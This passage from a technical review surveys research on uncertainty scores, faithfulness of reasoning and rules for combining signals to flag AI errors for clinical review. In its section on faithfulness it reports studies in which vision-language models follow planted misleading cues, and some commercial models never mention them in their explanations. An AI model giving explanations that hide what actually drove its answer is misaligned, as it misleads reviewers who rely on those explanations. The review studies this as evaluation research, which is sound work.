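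| Rates its reasoning | Gaps and contradictions between steps | A false starting point followed by valid steps |
| Writes reasoning that reads well | At most an indirect sign, such as hesitation on hard questions | Any error in fluent text |
| Describes how it reached the answer | Which evidence a reviewer should check | Whether that evidence was right |

Most of the evidence concerns the first. The main study below on the second used a separate judge model, so it is only indirect evidence about self-rating.

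### How written reasoning affects uncertainty scores

Written reasoning can make uncertainty scores worse even when it improves the answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four vision-language models (Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B) with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL 8B with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. The tasks were to recognise cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets), answer questions about photographs using outside knowledge (OK-VQA), answer university-level questions shown as images (MMMU-Pro) and solve mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVista).

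Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They compute it by rejecting answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plotting the error rate of the rest. PRR is the area between this curve and the one for random rejection, divided by the corresponding area for a perfect ranking. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. PRR depends little on accuracy, so it can show whether the ranking itself changed.

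The table gives accuracy and PRR for Qwen3-VL 8B, first without and then with written reasoning. For self-reported confidence, the model receives the question, the image and its answer, and must output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The sampled score averages the log-probabilities of ten answers.

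| Task | Accuracy (%) | Answer probability | Sampled answer probabilities | Self-reported confidence | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.645 → 0.185 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.515 → 0.322 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.447 → 0.315 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
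| MathVista | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.440 → 0.279 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

The other models followed much the same pattern. The PRR of answer probability fell in all 20 combinations of model and task, including those with the Thinking model. Self-consistency improved in all 15 combinations that involved questions but got worse for every model on Oxford Pets, although Welch and colleagues call it robust. The PRR of self-reported confidence fell in 14 of the 20 combinations, including all four with the Thinking model.

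### Why the answer becomes almost certain

Welch and colleagues propose implicit answer conditioning as the explanation. As a reasoning chain approaches a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it. In one of their examples, the correct length is 2 inches and the model answers 3. The probability of "3" climbs as the chain converges on it, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

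The probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that the model could write:

P(answer | image) = Σ P(chain | image) × P(answer | image, chain)

Once a chain implies its answer, the last factor is close to 1, and the uncertainty lies almost entirely in which chain the model happens to write. Suppose a model concludes that an ECG shows atrial fibrillation in 60 per cent of its chains and a normal rhythm in the other 40 per cent. It then writes the implied answer with a probability of 0.99. These are the scores for ten samples that split six to four:

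| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sampled answer | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Average of −log p over ten samples | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Self-consistency | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Self-consistency avoids this problem because the model generates a new reasoning chain for each sample. Averaging the probabilities of ten sampled answers does not solve it, because the model computes each probability after generating the chain for that answer.

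Several observations support this account. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the chain ended in a right or a wrong answer. The length of the chains does not explain the increase, because longer chains had lower confidence. The final answer did have a higher probability in chains that named it more often, even when it was wrong. In an extreme version of the test, the model reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, the probability it gave its answers was close to 1.

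Welch and colleagues also masked every mention of the predicted answer in the reasoning chain and recomputed the answer's probability. On OK-VQA, this raised the PRR of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking the answer raised PRR from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 without reasoning. This smaller gain is compatible with the proposed mechanism, because a calculation can imply its result without stating it, but the masking evidence is much stronger for OK-VQA.

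Self-reported confidence avoids the direct effect because it comes from the model's answer to a new question, but there may still be an indirect effect. In the reasoning condition, the prompt asks for a short explanation before the "yes" or "no", and that explanation could make the final word predictable in the same way.

It may be better to skip reasoning where it does not improve the answers. All four prompted models were less accurate on OK-VQA when they reasoned. For three of them, the probability of a direct answer also ranked errors better than self-consistency across ten reasoning chains, and it required only one short answer.

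### Why text-only research found an improvement

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about verbalised confidence. They compared six models trained to reason at length with their ordinary counterparts, all built on models with 32 billion parameters, on six sets of text questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical in every column. This looks like a copying error, and it could affect up to six comparisons.

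On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, at almost the same accuracy. AUROC improved much less, from 0.769 to 0.782. More than 80 per cent of the non-reasoning model's answers fell in the 85 or 95 per cent confidence bins, while the reasoning model's answers were spread over a wider range.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and had it state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

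| Reasoning provided | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The passage in which the model assesses its own confidence contributed far less than considering other answers and going back over earlier steps. A chain of reasoning that supports only the final answer had a slightly worse expected calibration error (ECE) than no chain, which fits the idea that one-sided reasoning inflates confidence. Making the model think longer did not reliably help on its own.

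Much of the conflict with the vision-language results arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues had the ordinary models write out reasoning too, so the improvement they found is over plain step-by-step reasoning, not over direct answers. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the ordinary models had better Brier scores when they answered without any reasoning than at the end of their chains of reasoning, as Welch and colleagues would have predicted.

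The two studies also differ in whether they emphasise calibration or ranking. Verbalised confidence can become better calibrated without getting much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, as on TriviaQA. In the vision-language tests, reasoning improved the ECE of self-reported confidence in 10 of 16 combinations, including all eight on MMMU-Pro and MathVista, but often worsened its ranking.

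The kind of reasoning may also matter. Qwen3-VL 8B wrote only about 49 tokens of reasoning per question on OK-VQA, which leaves little room to consider alternative answers. Short reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Thinking model wrote nearly 1,400 tokens per question on MathVista and its self-reported confidence still ranked answers worse than that of the model without reasoning (0.291 against 0.473). Images may add a further difficulty, because a model can reason at length about several diagnoses without examining a blurred tracing more closely. Neither study tested this, which would require giving one model the same cases both as images and as accurate written descriptions.

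### Correct answers with unsupported reasoning

A model can answer correctly and confidently even when its reasoning contains an obvious falsehood. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, describe a science question whose correct answer is a swallow, because its young hatch from eggs. The original model chose the swallow with almost complete confidence, but stated in its reasoning that bats lay eggs. Training that rewarded only correct answers did not remove this claim. An uncertainty score based on the answer would rightly be low, but a reader who trusted the explanation would come to believe that bats lay eggs.

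CoRA trains a model to make its confidence match the quality of its reasoning. It uses three quantities:

- A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
- C is the probability of the chosen option after the reasoning, rescaled so that all the options add up to 1.
- Q is a judge model's rating of how well the reasoning supports the chosen answer, from 0 to 1.

The judge rates the use of evidence, the coherence of the steps, the link to the answer and similar qualities, without access to the correct answer. CoRA first computes an alignment score T, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and then the reward R:

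T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 max(Q − C, 0)

R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

The invented cases below show how this works.

| Case | C | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Right, reasoning with a false claim | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Right, same false claim, lower confidence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Wrong, plausible reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
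| Wrong, weak reasoning, lower confidence | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

Correctness has by far the largest effect on the reward. But the training method compares eight answers to the same question, so when all eight are right, the quality of the reasoning and how well it matches confidence determine which answers the model learns to prefer. If the reward depended on correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from such a question.

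Xiong and colleagues trained three text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 200 questions from each of three datasets, and tested them on 500 others. CoRA had the lowest alignment error, the average gap between C and Q, in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 26.5 per cent, matches the average for the three models on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, compared with training on correctness alone. CoRA also had the lowest ECE for all three models on MathQA, but for only two of the six combinations on the medical and science questions.

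A smaller gap between confidence and rated reasoning does not make the answers more trustworthy. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, CoRA cut this gap (the alignment error) for Gemma 2 9B from 0.169 to 0.060 compared with training on correctness alone. The main judge's average rating of the reasoning rose from 0.826 to 0.945, but accuracy rose only from 54.6 to 55.6 per cent. The reported ECE of about 0.42 suggests that average confidence stayed near 0.98, so the gap seems to have narrowed because the reasoning received higher ratings. Confidence and the main judge's rating were both far above accuracy, as were the lower average ratings of 0.787 and 0.841 from two other judges.

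The choice of C contributes to the problem because C is a token probability computed after the reasoning, and implicit answer conditioning inflates such scores.

CoRA also tests whether the style of the reasoning predicts correctness, using a simple classifier with features such as length, hedging, connecting words, repetition and signs of backtracking. Across all models and training methods, the classifier's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.85 on mathematics but only 0.50 to 0.61 on medicine and 0.48 to 0.63 on elementary science. Style may therefore help detect a faulty calculation, but it is little help in judging whether a medical fact is right.

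### Whether the reasoning describes what produced the answer

Researchers call a reasoning chain faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to plant a cue and check whether the model follows it without mentioning it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this with vision-language models in *Beyond What They Say*. In one task, the model had to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers left the polygon unchanged but added marks to the image that suggested a wrong option. Some versions also had a misleading hint in the text.

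These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues:

| Misleading cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 | 40 |
| Marks in the image and a hint in the text | 49 | 6 |

With both cues, the explanations acknowledged outside influence much more often, but the answers got worse. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers in the second row, 35 mentioned only the text hint and 8 mentioned the marks in the image. A reviewer might therefore discount the hint without suspecting the image.

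Prompting the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not stop it from following them. On 40 matched polygon scenes, the number of cases with an unmentioned cue fell from six to none, but the model still followed the cue in 39. Errors increased in seven of twelve comparisons across models and tasks, stayed level in two and decreased in three.

In small tests of commercial models from 2026, GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them in its explanations. It followed none of the cues on 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that models still make these errors, both with and without acknowledging the cues.

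In another experiment, Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested how much the reasoning itself contributes. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, and different openings to continue from. The model gave 3 correct answers when the opening was reasoning written under the influence of the cues, and 30 when it was reasoning from a clean version without them. It gave 38 when the opening only suggested the answer from the clean version, and 1 when the opening was the clean reasoning with the answer removed. As in the masking test on OK-VQA, naming the answer mattered a great deal. But removing the answer also removed other content, so this doesn't prove that the visual reasoning was useless.

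Models that use images in their reasoning can have a similar weakness. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied models that insert visual information, such as part of the picture, between written steps. This information was often inaccurate even when the answer was right. Corrupting it hardly changed the predictions, while altering the written steps changed them significantly. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded the format of such reasoning without checking its content.

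A reasoning step can match the image (grounding) without having influenced the answer (faithfulness), but some papers use similar terms for both. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" for whether the steps match the image, and finds that this corresponds only weakly to a correct final answer.

A model can give unfaithful reasoning and still answer correctly, because the real source of its answer may be reliable. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a referral note, then write a paragraph about an irregular rhythm in a tracing that it barely used. Its answer will be right if the note is right. The polygon tests measured a version of this effect. Helpful marks in the image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 50 to 91 per cent over 100 scenes, although the marks gave no information about how to recognise colours.

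In the opposite case, a model bases its diagnosis on the tracing but mistakes electrical noise for an irregular rhythm. Its chain of reasoning is faithful because it describes exactly what produced the answer, but the answer is wrong. A cardiologist who finds the misreading in a faithful chain knows that the diagnosis has lost its support. Checking an unfaithful chain reveals little about the answer, whether or not the cardiologist finds a mistake.

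### Whether people judge coherence better

People can use knowledge that an embedding lacks, but they may not agree on what coherent reasoning looks like. *DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses depression risk from video blogs. The system lists evidence from the words, voice and image, then generates arguments for and against each interpretation before assessing the risk. Five psychiatrists, who did not know the correct labels, rated the relevance of the evidence and the coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 5 on 30 cases.

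The average rating for coherence was 3.71, and 82 per cent of the individual ratings were at or above the midpoint. The clinicians agreed very little, with intraclass correlations of 0.067 and 0.289 on the two scales. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases rather than from differences between raters or from chance.

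Averaging several raters helps. If the published values describe single raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For five raters, this gives 0.26 and 0.67, so even a panel of five psychiatrists would rank the cases unreliably on one of the two scales. The correlations may be low partly because the cases were similar in quality, so raters had few real differences to agree on. But a rating that hardly distinguishes between cases cannot help a hospital choose which ones to review.

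Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the system was correct more often on cases with higher ratings, and 30 cases would probably be too few to tell. The system was right on 92 per cent of the full dataset, so a typical sample of 30 would contain only two or three errors.

The psychiatrists' written comments were more informative than their scores. The psychiatrists found that the system had treated song lyrics in the background as the speaker's own words, attributed a general statement about suicide risk to the speaker personally, and interpreted a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as a persistent sleep problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that reasoning can remain coherent after such a mistake. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the first step of the reasoning with the recording.

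People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In the study of misleading cues, two annotators judging whether an explanation mentioned a particular cue agreed 86 per cent of the time for image cues and 91 per cent for text cues. This task is easier than assessing psychiatric reasoning, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests replacing "How coherent is this?" with questions such as "Did the patient say this?"

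### When self-assessment ranks answers usefully

Self-reported confidence can work well for some combinations of model and task. Without written reasoning, it reached a PRR of 0.770 for Qwen3-VL 32B on Oxford Pets, the highest of any score for that model. With reasoning, it reached 0.711 for the same model on MathVista, compared with 0.501 for self-consistency. For Gemma 3 4B, it was almost useless on MathVista, with a PRR of 0.022 without reasoning and 0.083 with it.

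Verbalised confidence has also had mixed results. Dang and colleagues asked seven vision-language models to state a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions, without written reasoning in the main tests. On three general benchmarks, all seven models' stated probabilities were worse than their token probabilities at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On ConBench, one of the three, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.777 for stated confidence and 0.905 for token confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AUROC for stated confidence was 0.359, which means its wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence than its correct ones.

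The order reversed for four of the open models on MMMU-Pro, with stated confidence having a higher AUROC than token confidence. For InternVL2.5-4B, the values were 0.777 and 0.316. Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50 per cent whenever a model gave no usable figure, which may have affected some of these results.

The value of self-judgement varies just as much among text models. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a model's confidence in a direct answer to decide whether it should try again with reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true often did worse than choosing at random which questions to retry, while measures based on the answer's token probabilities did better. For Qwen3-32B, the probability the model gave to its answer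 being true worked best. No method consistently beat random choice for Qwen3-8B. On the two larger models, choosing with a suitable score could match the accuracy of always reasoning while using reasoning about 30 to 40 per cent less often.

The positive results for self-assessment therefore apply to specific models, mostly open ones with up to 32 billion parameters. They do not establish that self-assessment is good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in the strongest multimodal models of late 2026. A hospital could easily collect self-reported confidence, but would have to test it on its own cases with known answers and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the reasoning prompt. If the model writes reasoning before its diagnosis, the evidence from question-answering tasks favours self-consistency, but the Oxford Pets results are a reason for caution when the task is mainly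 to recognise a pattern in an image, as in reading an ECG.

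## Combining the signals into one score

A hospital that measures confidence in each modality, agreement between models and coherence of reasoning has to make one decision per case from three numbers. Whether two cases are handled the same way depends on the rule for combining those numbers. Suppose one case has uncertainties of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.20 on the three signals, in that order, and another has 0.40 on each. Both average 0.40, even though the models strongly disagree in the first case and the second has only moderate uncertainty on every signal.

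### Five rules and the data they need

| Rule | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | The scales are comparable, and a good value on one signal can make up for a bad value on another | None, if someone simply chooses the weights |
| Average of ranks | All signals are equally useful, and only the order of cases matters | Past cases, without known answers |
| Fitted logistic model | Future errors resemble past ones | Hundreds of cases with known answers, including enough errors |
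| Escalate if any signal is high | Each signal can reveal an error by itself | Past cases to set the thresholds, and known answers to check that each signal deserves one |
| Keep the signals separate | The reviewer knows what to do about each one | None to display them, but known answers to learn what the values mean |

HetMedAgent uses the first rule. Ranking replaces each value with its position among past cases, which gives every signal the same spread but discards how far apart the values are. In HetMedAgent, conflicts of 0.6 and 0.9 would both be far above the average, so they would rank near the top and count almost equally.

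A logistic model learns the weights from past cases and turns the sum into a probability of error:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃)))

Here u₁ to u₃ are the signals, and b and the w's are the learned numbers. This is still a weighted sum, so a good value on one signal can offset a bad value on another. Errors are usually scarce in the data. If 15 per cent of answers are wrong, 500 labelled cases contain only 75 errors. *VERDI* (2026), which estimates the confidence of language models that act as judges, therefore limits its logistic model to seven signals and penalises large weights. Ghinassi and colleagues fitted a logistic model to their five chain measures, but used a single measure instead whenever that did better on validation data.

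Multiplying confidences is another option that needs no labels. The CoCoA method, which *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) includes among its scores, multiplies an answer's length-adjusted probability by its similarity to other sampled answers. One low value reduces the score more than it would in an average. For example, a probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.4 have a product of 0.36 but an average of 0.65.

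Escalating a case whenever any signal is high completely prevents low signals from offsetting a high one. With thresholds of 0.8, this rule would send the first of the two cases above to a person and let the second through. But each added signal increases the workload. Three independent signals that each flag 10 per cent of cases together flag 27 per cent. To keep the total at 10 per cent, each could flag only about 3.5 per cent.

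Separate signals are most useful when they lead to different actions, such as retaking a tracing or asking for another opinion. But the hospital still needs a rule to decide which cases a reviewer sees.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

A signal that hardly varies between cases has little effect on their ranking, whatever its weight. If signals are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. Of the three standard deviations below, the middle one is close to that of HetMedAgent's conflict scores, and the other two are invented.

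| Signal | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of the sum's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 73% |
| Conflict | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 22% |
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 5% |

All three signals have a weight of one third, but the order of the cases depends mostly on confidence because it varies the most. The usual remedy is to standardise each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which requires past cases but no labels. HetMedAgent does not standardise its signals, so confidence may have seemed to matter most in its ablation because it is more informative or only because it varies more.

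Standardising the signals gives them equal influence, which is not necessarily the right goal. A signal can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to errors, and after standardising, a useless signal has as much influence as a good one.

### What a second signal adds

A simple model shows how much a second signal can help. Assume that a signal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among correct answers, and the same distribution shifted up by d among wrong ones. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random correct answer's score then has mean d and variance 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

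AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.545.

Now add a second signal that is equally good. Let r be the correlation between the two signals among answers that are all correct, or all wrong. The gap between the means doubles to 2d, while the standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2r). Dividing one by the other gives the new separation:

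d_sum = d × √(2 / (1 + r))

The last column below applies the model to a hospital where 15 per cent of answers are wrong and clinicians review the 20 per cent of cases with the highest scores.

| Signals | AUROC | Share of errors reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.650 | 35% |
| Two, r = 0 | 0.707 | 41% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 0.672 | 37% |
| Two, r = 0.9 | 0.654 | 35% |

If a model made 90 errors in 600 cases, adding an independent second signal would send roughly six more of those errors to a clinician, compared with less than one more if the second signal had a correlation of 0.9 with the first.

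For n equally good signals, the factor becomes √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)), which is the square root of the effective number of votes in the formula for panels of models. Five signals correlated at 0.9 reach an AUROC of only 0.656, and adding more could not raise it above 0.658. Combining several measures of a reasoning chain therefore gains little when the confidences based on them correlate at 0.91 to 0.94. Some sums also contain fewer signals than they appear to. For example, the aleatoric and epistemic terms of Hamidieh and colleagues add up to a single average distance.

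A weak second signal can also do harm. Suppose two independent signals have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.55. If they are standardised and added with equal weights, the sum has an AUROC of 0.71, which is worse than the stronger signal alone. The best weights, which favour the stronger signal by about five to one, raise the AUROC to 0.754. With equal weights, the second signal would need an AUROC of at least 0.61 to help. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for signals of similar quality, but checking that they are similar requires measuring their quality first.

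Unequal spreads can make this worse. If only the coherence signal in the earlier table were informative, with an AUROC of 0.75, the plain sum would have an AUROC of about 0.56, because variation in the other two signals would dominate the sum.

Real signals are not normally distributed, and many have ties or long tails. The model is only a guide to what is plausible, so testing is still necessary.

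### Stated confidence and repeated answers on ultrasound cases

One promising pair of signals is a model's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers over repeated runs. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), using 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case included ultrasound images, sometimes with other scans, and had five possible answers. The researchers ran each of four models 20 times per case and had it state its confidence with every answer.

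The hybrid measure, called the Top Weighted Score, multiplies each answer's share of the 20 runs by its average stated confidence and takes the highest product. In the paper's example, answer A appears 12 times with an average confidence of 80 per cent and B appears 8 times with 90 per cent. A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.36, so the system returns A and its score.

These AUROCs come from the corrected version of the paper. The entropy score measures how widely the 20 answers are spread over the five options.

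| Model | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Majority share | Entropy score | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

The hybrid was best for three of the four models. For Claude, the confidence stated in the first answer did better and needed one run instead of 20. On average, the hybrid scored only about 0.01 higher than each model's best single measure. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.2 wide, so these differences are too small to show which measure is better.

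The results fit the idea that stated confidence and consistency contain different information. If average stated confidence and majority share were independent given correctness, the normal model with the best weights would predict combined AUROCs of 0.82, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.62, in the order of the table. The hybrid's AUROCs are close to these except for Claude, where the hybrid's is lower. Stated confidence probably helps in part by distinguishing among cases in which all 20 answers agree, since these have the same majority share.

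The hybrid also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for three of the models. For GPT-5, its ECE was 0.098, compared with 0.206 for the majority share and 0.172 for average stated confidence. Part of this improvement arises because the product can never exceed the majority share, so it lowers the confidence of models that are usually overconfident. For GPT-4o, the hybrid's ECE was still 0.356.

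Han and colleagues devised the hybrid after seeing the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, which they acknowledge risks overfitting. Some of the measures also scored different answers. The first stated confidence applied to the first answer, which for Claude was right in 46 cases, while majority share applied to the most common answer, which was right in 52. Repeated runs are also slow. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case, compared with 71 seconds for one, although Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable estimates.

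### A predictor trained on many signals

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, learned the weights instead of choosing them. Their system decides whether to trust a language model's judgement that a post breaks a content rule. The model answers with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear rule. A second, much simpler model then predicts whether the answer is right, using three groups of signals:

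- measures of the answer's token probabilities, such as the highest probability, the margin and the entropy
- the confidence that the model states
- whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive codes

The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. The penalty helps because many of the signals overlap. A final calibration step turns the regression's output into a probability.

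Bachar and colleagues tested the method on 1,680 English texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The typical training set had about 3,500 examples for text and 800 for video. A text post can count as an example under several rules. The table compares the trained predictor's AUROC with that of the best of three token measures.

| Model | Text: best token measure | Text: trained predictor | Video: best token measure | Video: trained predictor |
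|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 0.748 | 0.747 |
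| Llama 3.2 11B | not tested | not tested | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the predictor did better for all seven models, with an average gain of 0.037. On video, it did better for only three of nine, with an average gain of 0.002. The smaller training set may be one reason. With only 45 errors in each video test set, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the video differences could be due to chance.

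The AUROCs of the three token measures were within 0.01 of each other for every model, as expected from three summaries of the same probabilities. The gain on text therefore probably comes mainly from the other two groups. Removing stated confidence raised the system's costs by roughly 5 to 15 per cent. But the paper does not compare the predictor with stated confidence alone, so the best token measure may not have been the best single signal.

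Bachar and colleagues emphasise savings, which they estimate from the costs of human review and of missed errors. These comparisons are harder to interpret because each method escalated a different number of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on video, the estimated cost fell from $51 with the best token measure to $40 with the predictor, even though the predictor ranked errors worse. The predictor escalated 20 cases, compared with 90 for the token measure. Escalating nothing would have cost $42, so most of the apparent saving came from avoiding a badly chosen threshold.

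The team also extracted signals from written reasoning but left them out of the reported results, because reasoning had inflated confidence and made calibration worse. The predictor therefore contains no measure of coherence.

### Two medical formulas with untested weights

The composite in OA-MAP, the knee system from Chen and colleagues, starts with each model's distance from its decision boundary. For a model with score p and cut-off τ, the uncertainty is

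u = 1 − (p − τ)/(1 − τ) if p is at or above τ, and u = 1 − (τ − p)/τ if it is below

For each model, u is 1 when the score is at the cut-off and 0 when the score is 0 or 1. The system averages u over the MRI, X-ray and clinical data models to get the first component. The second component, conflict, is the average difference in scores across all pairs of models, where a pair counts as 0 if both models predict the same outcome.

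The third component is a lack of support in published research. For each feature that strongly affects the prediction, the system searches for papers and checks whether they report an association in the same direction as the model's. With N comparable papers, the support for the feature is

support = directional agreement × (1 − exp(−N/2))

Directional agreement is 1 if all the papers support the model, 0.5 if all are inconclusive and 0 if all conflict with it. A feature's support is 0.39 with one supporting paper, 0.92 with five and 0 with no comparable papers. The system averages support across features, giving more weight to those that affect the prediction more, and subtracts the average from 1.

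In the paper's worked case, the three components are 0.781, 0.096 and 0.860. The last is literature support, which supplies about half of the total. Without it, the average would be 0.438, below the review threshold of 0.5. But literature support concerns the general relationship between a feature and the disease, and Chen and colleagues note that it does not establish whether the prediction for this patient is correct. If most of the model's features lack comparable studies, every patient will get a high value. The component then mainly lowers the effective threshold for review and does little to identify doubtful cases.

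The first two components also tend to offset each other. If the models disagree and their scores are at the extremes, conflict reaches 0.667, the maximum for three models, but the boundary component falls to 0. Review then requires a literature component above 0.83.

Another problem is that the composite uses only the three separate models, while the final prediction comes from a fourth model that combines all the data. In the worked case, the fourth model's boundary uncertainty was 0.35, much lower than the 0.78 in the composite. The formula may still be useful as a warning that the evidence is mixed, but it does not directly measure uncertainty about the answer the clinician receives.

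Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *MedRLM*, proposes a system that analyses records, images and sensor data in several passes and advises on referral. Its composite has four terms:

U = β₁(1 − highest class probability) + β₂ × variance of the risk scores + β₃(1 − average stated confidence) + β₄ × evidence conflict

The variance term measures how much the risk scores differ across repeated reasoning runs. With equal weights, it would have little influence on the combined score. Risk scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 differ too much to be of much use to a clinician, but their variance is only 0.045. A fall in stated confidence from 90 to 80 per cent would add more than twice as much to the combined score. Using the standard deviation instead, which is 0.21 here, would reduce the problem.

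Both papers propose what to measure, but neither tests the weights that set how much each part counts. Chen and colleagues tested only their prediction models, on 100 patients. Aueawatthanaphisut gives no values for the four weights and had not yet run the complete system on patient data.

### Separating low confidence from disagreement

A mean can be the same when several sources are all moderately confident as when two are confident and one disagrees. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji et al., 2026) uses two numbers to distinguish these cases. Its system checks each step of a vision-language model's reasoning with three judges, all copies of one model with different instructions. The visual judge checks the step against the image, the logical judge checks whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge checks its relevance to the question. Each gives a score from 0 to 1.

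The system then moves each judge's score part of the way towards the others'. If a is the original score and s the adjusted one, then for each judge

s = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + λa) / (1 + λ)

A higher λ keeps a judge closer to its original score. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. Solving the three equations together gives the adjusted scores. The system accepts a step if the mean of these scores is above 0.6 and their dispersion, the average distance from that mean, is below 0.1.

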